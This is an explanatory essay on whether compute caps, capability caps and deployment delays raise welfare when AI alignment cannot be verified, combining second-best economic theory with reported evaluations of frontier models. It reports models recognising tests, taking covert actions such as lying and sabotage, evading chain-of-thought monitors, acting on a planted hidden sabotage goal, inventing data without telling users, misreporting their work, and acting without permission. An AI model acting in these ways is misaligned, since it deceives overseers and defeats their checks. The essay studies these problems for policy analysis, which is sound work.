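# Restricting AI when its safety cannot be verified: the second-best case for compute limits, capability caps and deployment delays

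## Background: what regulators cannot verify, and what they can restrict instead

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) want to admit safe systems to the market and keep dangerous ones off it. For the most capable systems they cannot yet do so case by case, because nobody has a test that reliably tells the two apart. Officials can observe cruder facts: how much computing power went into a system, how it scores on measures of ability, and when its developer wants to release it. A rule that limits any of these will also hold back systems that are safe and useful. Economists call such a rule a second-best policy, meaning one that makes sense, if it does, only because the ideal policy is unavailable. There is a fair amount of theory about whether limits of this kind leave people better off and, since 2026, some practical experience.

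Suppose a developer asks a regulator to license a system that writes software and works unsupervised for days at a time on a company's computers. The regulator's staff test it on several thousand tasks. In some, it could finish faster by using files that its instructions put off limits. In others, it could hide a failed result from the user. It behaves well every time. The system may have the goals its developer intended, or it may have somewhat different goals and have recognised the tasks as tests. More tasks of the same sort will not show which explanation is right, but the regulator must still decide whether to license the system.

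The property at issue is alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Alignment is narrower than safety, because an aligned system may well help a user with criminal intentions unless something else stops it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises a proposal in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Direct verification means establishing, by test or inspection, that a system is aligned, reliably enough to make permission depend on it. Developers routinely test for alignment, but they have no test reliable enough to base a licence on.

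Regulators have reason to intervene because of external harm, the expected damage that falls on people other than the developer and that the developer does not pay for. A company deciding whether to release a model weighs its expected revenue against its own expected losses and ignores external harm. If regulators knew how much external harm each system would cause, they could treat each one according to its true safety, permitting exactly those whose benefits exceed their full costs. This would be the first best, the best outcome attainable when society can meet every condition for efficiency. The second best is the best outcome attainable when at least one of those conditions cannot be met. Here, the unmet condition is full information. According to the theory of the second best, a restriction that would be pure waste if regulators had full information may raise welfare when they lack it.

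### The instruments

The usual starting point is compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as reporting the training run to an authority. A compute cap is an amount that a developer may not exceed. A threshold does not by itself forbid training above it, so a cap is far more burdensome for developers than a threshold set at the same number of FLOP.

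A capability cap limits the abilities a system may have, or those its operator may let it use, regardless of how much compute went into it. Altman and Brockman propose common safety standards that would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would move as confidence in alignment techniques grows, an approach that closely follows second-best reasoning because it ties the restriction to how well safety can be verified. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each set level of capability. As InfoCom notes, the proposal does not specify who would enforce these rules, and measuring capability is a separate problem.

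Other restrictions control timing. A deployment delay is a required wait before a developer releases a system it already has, or releases it more widely. A development pause is a period in which a developer does not make its most capable systems more capable. During a three-month deployment delay, a company can still train the model's successor, which a development pause would prohibit.

OpenAI tried voluntary versions of both in 2026. It held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A month earlier, it had put its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before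 proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). So at least one developer has already based its own decision to continue on how much it can verify.

### Why direct verification falls short

The obvious method is to test a system's behaviour, but ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a system misbehaves on a fraction *p* of the tasks it will meet in use, the chance that it passes *n* independent test tasks without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million therefore needs about three million test tasks with no failures. This calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and has to rely on proxies, so it remains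 uncertain how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations.

The results of pre-deployment tests sometimes carry over badly to actual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, compared copies of a model saved early and late in one experimental training run at OpenAI. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for successful outputs. It trained the model only for ability and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's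 written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, which shows that recognition can grow as a by-product of training for ability. However, one run at one company cannot establish the rate in released models, and the count misses any recognition that the model did not write down.

A model's recognition that it is being evaluated is a problem if it changes the model's behaviour, as it did in OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research altered what o3's reasoning contained about being evaluated and found that such reasoning causes the model to take fewer covert actions, such as lying or quietly sabotaging work.

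That complicates the study's otherwise encouraging main result. Training against covert behaviour cut its rate over 26 evaluations from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. Over the same training, explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. If the two sets of rates are averages over the same samples, recognition that the models wrote down can explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert behaviour fell in o3, and at most 5.5 of the 8.4 in o4-mini. In that case, most of the improvement in o3 is either real or due to recognition that the model did not write down, and the data do not show which.

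OpenAI later reported a surprising result: models that reason a great deal about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test ranked models roughly correctly even though it misjudged how often they respect warnings. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but a licensing office needs to know the actual rate. The difficulty is not fading with time, since newer and more capable models recognize tests more often, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese digest of OpenAI's figures.

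Because behaviour can mislead, one might also examine the reasoning behind it. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called the chain of thought, and developers run automated monitors over this text. The text is an incomplete record because much of a model's computation never appears in it. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. The finding rests largely on adversarial tests in which testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it concerns what Astra can do under such instructions more than what it usually does.

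In the same document, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Astra could be both better aligned and harder to monitor, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good conduct when the model has also become harder to monitor. Misconduct that leaves traces in the model's actions should still show up.

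The model's design may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language because the model uses a new, more efficient architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original press report had spread undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, would avoid these problems if it were more advanced, but its methods so far explain only parts of a model's computation. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI already runs classifiers on its models' internal activity at every word fragment they produce, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. These classifiers can flag patterns that resemble those their builders trained them to find, but no current method can give a complete list of a model's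 goals. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on isolating its models during training.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several recent papers make the stronger claim that verification is impossible in principle. The oldest basis for this claim is Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that no procedure can evaluate alignment in general for Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The result concerns behaviour over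 all inputs, an infinite set, and does not apply to properties of a system's description, such as its number of states.

A regulator does not need a procedure that works for every program, because it can certify the systems it is able to certify and refuse the others. It can also answer bounded questions, such as whether a system breaks a rule within ten thousand steps on a given input, by running the system. But a regulator that works from a finite set of rules and refuses whatever it cannot certify will refuse some safe programs (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, 2026). A compute cap also blocks some safe systems, presumably more of them.

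For finite networks, the obstacle to verification is computing time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results showing that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, meaning that the worst-case running time of every known method grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Deciding whether an alignment property holds for all inputs of a feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, is at least as hard.

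Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, states the assumptions behind such results unusually openly. A system counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input, and the architecture must be able to implement any yes-or-no function of its inputs. Under these assumptions, verifying safety is coNP-complete. A single bad input disproves safety, but confirming that none exists can be as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables.

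Practical standards tolerate some errors. Yao extends the theorem to cover them, but only for tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate the system could have. If all inputs of *m* bits count equally, that rate is 2^−*m*, which is about one in a billion at 30 bits and below one in 10^30 at 100 bits, or roughly a dozen typed characters. By the paper's own formula, the intractable region shrinks as systems grow and eventually excludes a tolerance of one failure in a billion. Yao instead places that tolerance inside the region for any sufficiently complex system. Testing to that standard would still take about three billion representative trials without a failure, which is a serious practical obstacle but a different one from the intractability the theorem describes.

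Yao also anticipates the objection that worst cases seldom matter in practice, and replies that a capable misaligned system would seek out the situations its overseers had missed, making every deployment a worst case. That is a good reason to distrust random sampling, but it does not make the theorem a prediction about real systems. The hard cases in the proof are systems deliberately built around a logic puzzle, and whether ordinary training produces anything similar is an empirical question. Another of Yao's theorems shows that for any finite set of tests, some unsafe system passes them all. Likewise, this does not tell a regulator how likely developers are to train such a system, and the measurements of test recognition are more informative about that than the proofs.

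### How far partial verification can go

Engineers in other dangerous industries also work without such proofs. They write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a safety case for advanced AI may argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Only the last of these arguments requires verifying alignment.

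This is the most promising way around the problem, but it becomes harder to use as models improve. Developers could make an argument from inability for weak systems. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so that argument no longer holds for the model in cybersecurity. An argument from safeguards depends heavily on monitoring, which has also become harder.

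OpenAI has nonetheless moved towards safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. On paper, the procedure places some real checks on developers. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the safety argument, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, a journalist at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The guidelines cover reinforcement-learning training but not deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI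 plans to make training AI models safer*.

A regulator can rely on such documents only if they commit the company to something. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. Some frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions about pausing development, which limits what an outsider can check. The scores predate OpenAI's guidelines, and they measure only written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score suggests.

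Outside inspection has also begun. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study model internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls well short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

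There is also evidence that the tests are getting better. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI has also automated part of the search for problems by using AI agents to draw misbehaviour out of the model under study. The agents have found cases that fixed tests miss, such as a model inventing substitute data without telling the user. Head Topics adds that this method cannot show how often such things happen in ordinary use.

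Tests can also stop a release. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

A failed test is thus strong evidence even where a pass is weak evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one new system in ten is misaligned, that aligned systems always pass, and that misaligned ones pass with probability *q*. A system that passes then has a probability of 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9) of being misaligned. If an aligned system brings a benefit *B* and a misaligned one an external harm *H*, licensing a system that passes is worthwhile in expectation when *H* is less than 9*B*/*q*.

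Without a test, *q* is effectively 1, and the regulator should license a system only if the harm is less than nine times the benefit. A test that catches half of the misaligned systems raises this limit to eighteen times the benefit, and one that catches nine in ten raises it to ninety times. If models detect the test and only one misaligned system in ten fails it, the limit is ten times the benefit, only slightly higher than without a test.

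Partial verification may be enough for a system whose worst failure is a corrupted database, but it is not enough for one whose possible harm is thousands of times its benefit. Proposals for caps and pauses target systems of the second kind.

Much depends on *q*, but nobody knows its value for current models, because estimating it requires systems known to be misaligned. Researchers can create a few. Apollo Research trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the training against covert behaviour. Signs of the goal largely disappeared, but further probing still found cases in which the model acted on it. The researchers had planted the goal themselves and did not try to make the model resist the corrective training, so a goal that arose on its own in a more capable system could be harder to find. Any estimate would also need to be updated regularly. According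 to Head Topics, OpenAI has warned that what justified trust in one generation of models may not justify it in the next.

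## When a distorting restriction raises welfare

When a safety test misses most misaligned systems, a regulator who wants to reduce the harm further has to restrict systems that passed, and most of those are safe. Limiting all of them will lose some of the benefit of the safe ones. Economic theory gives a condition for when that loss is worth accepting, and a restriction can fail it even when the danger is real.

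### The theorem

An efficient economy requires, roughly, that every price equal the cost of producing one more unit. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if this requirement can't be met in one market, meeting it in the others can leave people worse off than departing from it. So there is no general justification for advising governments to meet the requirement in as many markets as they can.

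To prove it, they maximised welfare twice. Take three goods in amounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Welfare *U* depends on all three amounts, and so does *C*, the quantity of resources that producing them takes, which cannot exceed the supply. Write *U*₁ for the extra welfare from a little more of good 1 and *C*₁ for the extra resources it takes, and likewise for the other goods. If the supply of resources is the only constraint, welfare is highest where

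*U*₁/*U*₃ = *C*₁/*C*₃ and *U*₂/*U*₃ = *C*₂/*C*₃.

If either equation failed, moving resources from one good to another would produce a gain.

Now suppose that a monopolist marks up good 1 and the government can do nothing about it. The first equation becomes *U*₁/*U*₃ = *k*·*C*₁/*C*₃, where *k* is some number other than 1. Lipsey and Lancaster added this equation to the problem as a further constraint and maximised again. Each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much welfare would change if the constraint loosened slightly. With *λ* as the multiplier for resources and *μ* as the multiplier for the monopolist's equation, the solution requires

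*U*₂/*U*₃ = (*λC*₂ + *μD*₂) / (*λC*₃ + *μD*₃),

where *D*₂ and *D*₃ measure how a little more of good 2 or good 3 changes the difference between the two sides of the monopolist's equation. The old rule for good 2 survives only if *μ* is zero, which would mean that the markup does no damage, or if *D*₂/*D*₃ happens to equal *C*₂/*C*₃. Otherwise the best available policy breaks a rule that the government could have kept. (Anyone checking the original algebra should use the 1973 reprint, because the 1956 printing contains errors in its demonstrations, according to Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*.)

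Lancaster's illustration, which Gradoz quotes, has one competitive sector, one monopoly the government cannot regulate and one monopoly whose price the government sets. In general, the government should set that price above cost. If the goods are substitutes, the unregulated monopoly's markup drives some of its customers to the other sectors. Selling the regulated good at cost would draw away more customers, and a modest markup would return some of them to the unregulated monopoly.

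The effect can be large. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) works out a case with three equally important goods, one of which carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove. The best tax on the second good is then 4.6%. If that good already carries a tax of up to 9.6%, abolishing that tax lowers welfare, even though the efficiency rule for that market requires it.

The proof removes a presumption against adding distortions, but it is not a recommendation to add them. The size and even the sign of a useful distortion depend on the particular case. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives the example of a country that makes one good, imports two others and cannot change its tariff on one of the imports. The best tariff on the other import is above zero but lower than the fixed one if consumers treat that import as a substitute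 for both other goods. It is higher than the fixed tariff if they use that import together with the domestic good, and it becomes a subsidy if they use the two imports together. Lipsey still treats departures from a competitive market as undesirable until someone gives well-reasoned arguments for them.

### The condition for a cap on AI

For AI, the condition that cannot be met is full information. The regulator cannot tell which systems are safe, so it has to set the same limit for safe and unsafe ones. This is now a standard use of the theory. *Second-Best Theory* (2017), a survey of the field, describes modern work as treating limited government information as one of the constraints. A regulator could still follow the rule "do not restrict safe systems" by restricting nothing, but whether that is wise depends on how the expected harm from unsafe systems compares with the benefits lost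 by limiting safe ones.

Let a developer choose the scale *q* of a system, for example how much computing power it uses. (In the licensing example earlier, *q* stood for a pass rate.) The developer's private gain is *G*(*q*). Other people receive a benefit *s* per unit of scale that the developer cannot charge for, such as techniques that rivals copy. With probability *p* the system is misaligned and causes external harm *h*(*q*). Expected welfare is

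*W*(*q*) = *G*(*q*) + *sq* − *p*·*h*(*q*).

A developer who ignores other people expands until one more unit of scale would add nothing to the private gain. Giving up the last sliver of scale therefore costs the developer almost nothing. Everyone else loses *s* per unit and avoids expected harm of *p*·*h*′(*q*), where *h*′(*q*) is the extra harm from one more unit of scale. So a slight cap raises welfare if, at the scale the developer would choose,

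*p*·*h*′(*q*) > *s*.

Lipsey discusses a popular rule of thumb with the same logic: a small amount of a corrective policy always helps, because the benefit is first-order and the loss only second-order. He points out that the rule works only if the policy introduces a distortion where there was none. Here a distortion already exists because the developer does not collect *s*, which is why *s* appears as a threshold on the right-hand side.

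Suppose the private gain is 10*q* − *q*²/2, *s* is 2, the harm is *q*² and *p* is 0.2. These numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. The developer chooses a scale of 10. The private gain is then 50, other people's benefit is 20 and the expected harm is 20, so welfare is 50. At that scale the marginal expected harm, *p*·*h*′(*q*), is 4, which is twice *s*, so a cap can help. The best cap is about 8.57, which raises welfare to about 51.4.

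A cap of 7 gives 49.7, which is worse than no cap. The range of useful caps is narrow because each further cut hurts the developer more than the last and prevents less harm. In this example, the gain is largest when the cap is 1.43 below the developer's choice and falls to zero at exactly twice that distance. If *p* is below 0.1, the developer's choice is already smaller than the best scale, and no cap helps.

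The condition depends on how harm changes with scale, so looking at total harm can be misleading. If a misaligned system would do the same enormous damage at any scale, reducing the scale does no good, although banning the system might. The condition also applies only to slight caps. Suppose that a misaligned system is harmless up to a scale of 8 and causes harm of 100 beyond it. Without a cap, welfare is again 50. A cap of 9 lowers it to 47.5, because the system is just as dangerous as before and less useful. A cap of 8 raises it to 64. Much of the disagreement about where to set a cap, and about whether a cautious first step is worth taking, comes from different views about how harm changes with scale.

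### The cost of treating safe and unsafe systems alike

The best uniform cap yields a small net gain of 1.4, the difference between two larger effects. It lowers the value of a safe system from 70, at a scale of 10, to 66.1, and raises the value of an unsafe one from −30 to −7.3. Since four systems in five are safe, the average loss per system from capping safe systems is 3.1, and the average gain from capping unsafe ones is 4.5.

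If the regulator could identify the unsafe systems, it would hold them to a scale of 4 and leave the safe ones at 10. Welfare would then be 60.8. The uniform cap thus captures only about an eighth of what perfect identification would bring. (Even 60.8 falls short of the first best, which is 62.4, because safe developers still ignore the benefit *s* and stop at 10 when 12 would be better.)

A cap on scale has another drawback, which the formula leaves out because it treats *p* as fixed. A developer can make a system safer, but the cap gives no direct reason to do so. The same problem arises with pollution. Plott argues in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that when a factory's production gives off smoke, a corrective tax on the product is fundamentally wrong except under rather restrictive conditions. Such a tax encourages the factory only to make less, whereas a tax on the smoke itself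 would encourage it to burn more cleanly.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) contains a formal version for AI and cyberattacks. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it, and a breach harms outsiders as well as the firm. The regulator controls deployment but not defence. Let *λθ* be the firm's own loss per unit of deployment and *e* the harm to outsiders for each unit of that loss. When *λθ* is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on defence and a breach is certain. The regulator then does best to cut deployment by *eλθ* from the level the firm would choose, to account for the harm to outsiders. The firm still spends nothing on defending the remaining deployment, because its decision to defend depends only on its own loss per unit.

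### Adding an imperfect safety test

A test need not be very good to change the case for a uniform cap. Suppose, as before, that aligned systems always pass. The test catches some share of misaligned ones, which the regulator then holds to a scale of 4. The regulator can also cap the systems that pass. With the numbers of the example:

| Misaligned systems caught | Misaligned share of those that pass | Best cap on those that pass | Welfare, test alone | Welfare, test and cap |
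|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 8.57 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| 25% | 15.8% | 9.12 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 11.1% | 9.82 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 75% | 5.9% | none | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| 100% | 0% | none | 60.8 | 60.8 |

A test that catches only 14% of misaligned systems is worth slightly more than the best uniform cap without a test. If the test catches half, adding a cap raises welfare by only 0.02, and once it catches five in nine, any cap on the systems that pass lowers welfare. This is because the test removes harm without shrinking the safe systems.

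False alarms weaken this result somewhat. If the test catches half of the misaligned systems but also fails one in ten aligned systems, welfare drops from 55.4 to about 53.6, even when the regulator sets the best limit for the mix of systems that fail. The case for capping the systems that pass becomes slightly stronger, because fewer of them are aligned.

The size of the harm matters much more. If misaligned systems do ten times as much harm, capping the systems that pass the test is worthwhile unless the test catches more than about 96% of misaligned ones. Nobody has shown that an existing alignment test catches that many.

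A trial under controlled conditions might reveal more than a test can. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first decide whether to release a system at once or try it in a sandbox, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the social optimum without a lasting restriction on systems that turn out well. The result depends on the trial being informative, so a misaligned system that behaves well while in the sandbox would undermine it.

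### Market power, spillovers and entrenchment

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses a scale that is efficient apart from its effects on outsiders. A monopolist instead holds back output to keep its price up, so a restriction cuts output that was already too small. James Buchanan argued in 1969 that, for this reason, a corrective tax on a polluting monopolist can lower welfare even though it reduces pollution.

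The example shows how much this can matter. Read 10*q* − *q*²/2 as the joint gain of developers and their customers, which a competitive market maximises at a scale of 10. A single seller who charges everyone the same price earns (10 − *q*)*q* and stops at 5. Welfare is then 42.5, with the risk of misalignment unchanged, and it would rise if the seller expanded. Any cap that binds makes matters worse. The condition for a useful cap becomes

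*p*·*h*′(*q*) > *s* + (price − cost of one more unit),

and at a scale of 5 the markup is 5. The probability of misalignment would have to exceed 0.7 before a cap helped, compared with 0.1 under competition.

Monopoly is the extreme case of market power, and Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, found that corrective taxes might still be useful under it if the distortion from market power is small. A markup also tends to restrict use less when a developer can charge large and small customers different prices, because the developer then has less reason to price anyone out. But some markup is normal. Lipsey observes that firms with power over their prices vastly outnumber those without it. A race for market share may have the opposite effect, driving developers to build at a larger scale than even their joint profits justify, in which case a cap would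 also save them money.

The term *s* includes the benefits of innovation that developers don't capture. In the competitive example, no cap helps once *s* reaches 4, and it could be that high if one developer's discoveries lower everyone's costs for years. Lipsey complains that second-best calculations usually leave out technological change, even though small changes in the growth rate add up to large effects over time. If a restriction lowered annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, income after fifty years would be almost 5% lower.

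However, spillovers from AI research can also do harm. A method that rivals copy may make their systems more useful and also help them build systems whose safety nobody can verify. If the added danger outweighs the added usefulness, *s* is negative and the case for a cap gets stronger. Methods for making systems safer spill over too, so the sign of *s* may well differ between kinds of research.

Restrictions can also create the market power that later makes them harmful. A fixed ceiling on scale binds the largest developers first and gives smaller ones time to catch up. But a licensing procedure that costs every applicant the same amount favors established companies, which can spread the cost over far more sales than new ones can. If the procedure drove out all but one seller, welfare in the example would fall to 42.5, below the 50 with no restriction. The welfare calculation should therefore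 include the effect on entrants from the start, along with the direct effect on scale.

### Effects that pass through prices

The calculations above cover one developer and hold the rest of the economy fixed. But Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is about interdependence, and a restriction on AI in one industry changes wages and prices in others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, uses an economic model to trace some of these effects.

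Firms in the model give their AI capacity to agents, which divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. Each agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. As agents divert more capacity in total, a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

Markets restrain the agents to some extent. If they all divert more, less useful AI is left, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to stop. A higher chance of the common loss works against this restraint. It reduces the profit firms expect to keep but not the value of the score on the unauthorised task, so diversion becomes more attractive.

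The two forces can produce more than one stable outcome from the same starting conditions. In one numerical example, agents can divert either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect others to do. The model's formula gives a probability of the common loss of about 14% in the better outcome and about 99% in the worse one.

In an economy with a single sector, Pinter finds conditions under which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises human welfare. Individual investors overlook three effects of their combined expansion. It raises the probability of the common loss, and that higher probability makes agents divert more. It also bids up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and weakens the market's restraint on diversion. The wage effect disappears if owners hire workers before the agents allocate capacity, but the other two can still make investment excessive.

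With two sectors the result can reverse. Suppose consumers want software and devices together, and both industries use AI agents. More AI capacity in the device industry increases the output of devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. This raises the reward for useful work by agents in software firms. In Pinter's example, diversion in the software industry falls by more than diversion in the device industry rises, and people are better off with more AI. A small charge on capacity raises welfare if it is applied to one of the two industries and lowers welfare if it is applied to the other. The benefit from expansion disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other. As with the tariffs, whether the welfare effect is positive or negative depends on whether the goods are complements or substitutes.

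Pinter also considers owners who pay for checks that weaken their agents' incentive to divert. If every firm spends more on checks while keeping its capacity unchanged, wages rise and offset part of the effect, so the extra spending does not necessarily help. A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to checks can raise welfare without reducing useful production. This is one reason to link limits on scale to work on oversight.

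The model shows that these effects are possible but gives little indication of their size. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This was more an exploratory exercise than a measurement, and the losses are much greater in its adverse scenarios.

### Acting without the information

To apply the condition for a useful cap, a regulator would need to know *p*, *s*, the markup and how harm grows with scale. Critics of second-best theory consider such requirements fatal to it. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay from the *Cato Journal*, calls the theory an exercise in "filling imaginary economic boxes", suited to the blackboard but unable to help resolve public questions. Lipsey agrees with much of this. He thinks that nobody can calculate the second-best optimum for a real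 economy, because no model contains most of the distortions that exist, and that when innovation is rapid and uncertain, nobody can even define the efficient allocation in advance.

In the example, overestimating *p* is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose the true value is 0.2. A regulator who believes it is 0.3 sets a cap of 7.5 and still raises welfare slightly, to 50.6. One who believes it is 0.4 sets a cap of 6.67 and lowers welfare to 48.9. One who underestimates *p* sets a cap that is too loose, or none, but never does worse than having no cap. A regulator with a poor estimate should therefore lean towards a loose cap when harm rises as smoothly as it does here. This advice fails if harm jumps at some threshold, because a loose cap may be above that threshold.

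Yew-Kwang Ng offered a more general reply to the problem of ignorance. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (1977), he considers policymakers who face a distortion they cannot remove and who also lack information. In the worst case, which he calls informational poverty, they do not even know in which direction to move the policy they control. Ng argues that in that case they should follow the ordinary efficiency rule, as if the rest of the economy were efficient. As Lipsey explains in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, Ng assumes that welfare falls faster and faster as policy moves away from its best setting. If that setting is equally likely to lie on either side of the efficiency rule, a step away from the rule in the wrong direction lowers welfare more than an equal step in the right direction raises it, so any step away from the rule lowers welfare on average.

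A regulator deciding whether to cap AI scale at 9 might think that *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. The cap raises welfare by 1.3 if *p* is 0.2 and lowers it by 2.5 if *p* is 0. On average it lowers welfare by 0.6, so the regulator should not restrict scale, as Ng's argument implies.

The conclusion depends on the doubts balancing. If *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its average is 0.2, and the best cap is again 8.57, as it would be if the regulator were certain. Expected welfare in this model depends only on the average value of *p*, so uncertainty by itself is no argument against a cap. The prospect of learning more later may be an argument for waiting or for acting early. Informational poverty in Ng's sense means having no idea whether *p*·*h*′(*q*) is larger or smaller than *s*. People who favour restricting AI usually claim to know at least this, and their opponents usually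 deny that they do. Whether they know it seems the more useful thing to argue about, since a policymaker who knows the right direction can gain from a small enough step without knowing the best setting.

Lipsey raises two objections to Ng's argument. First, it starts from an economy that was fully efficient until a single distortion appeared, a situation no government has ever faced. Second, from any other starting point, the same reasoning implies that an uninformed policymaker should keep the current policy, whatever it is, so it gives no reason to move towards the efficiency rule. In the example of the fixed 10% tax, a government that followed the rule and abolished a 5% tax on the second good would make people worse off.

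In AI policy, even the status quo is ambiguous, and Ng's mathematics cannot be used to decide what it means. If it means the current rules, Lipsey's version is an argument against a new cap where none exists. If it means the current scale of systems, which developers keep increasing, the same version is an argument for holding scale where it is.

Lipsey also objects to the assumption that welfare falls ever faster as policy moves further from the optimum. If that were always true, a high enough tax on peanuts could drive a whole country's welfare to zero. In fact the damage levels off once people stop buying peanuts, and beyond that point a random change in the tax no longer lowers welfare on average. A cap on AI is similar, because the most it can destroy is the whole benefit of AI. The harm from having no cap may not level off in the same way. If it does not, the losses on the two sides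 lack the symmetry that Ng's advice relies on. Someone who expects AI to bring immense benefits can answer that the maximum loss from a cap is still very large.

In practice, Lipsey recommends pursuing a narrower goal than everyone's welfare. Economists who cannot find the best policy for a whole economy can still work out the cheapest way to cut a pollutant by a given amount, and can check the results against measurements. A regulator could likewise try to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by a given amount while giving up as little useful AI as possible. The results would be harder to measure, since nobody can observe the probability of an event that has not happened. Someone would also have to choose the amount, which again depends on how likely misalignment is and how much harm it would do, and both are unknown.

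## Assumptions about AI risk and the value of AI

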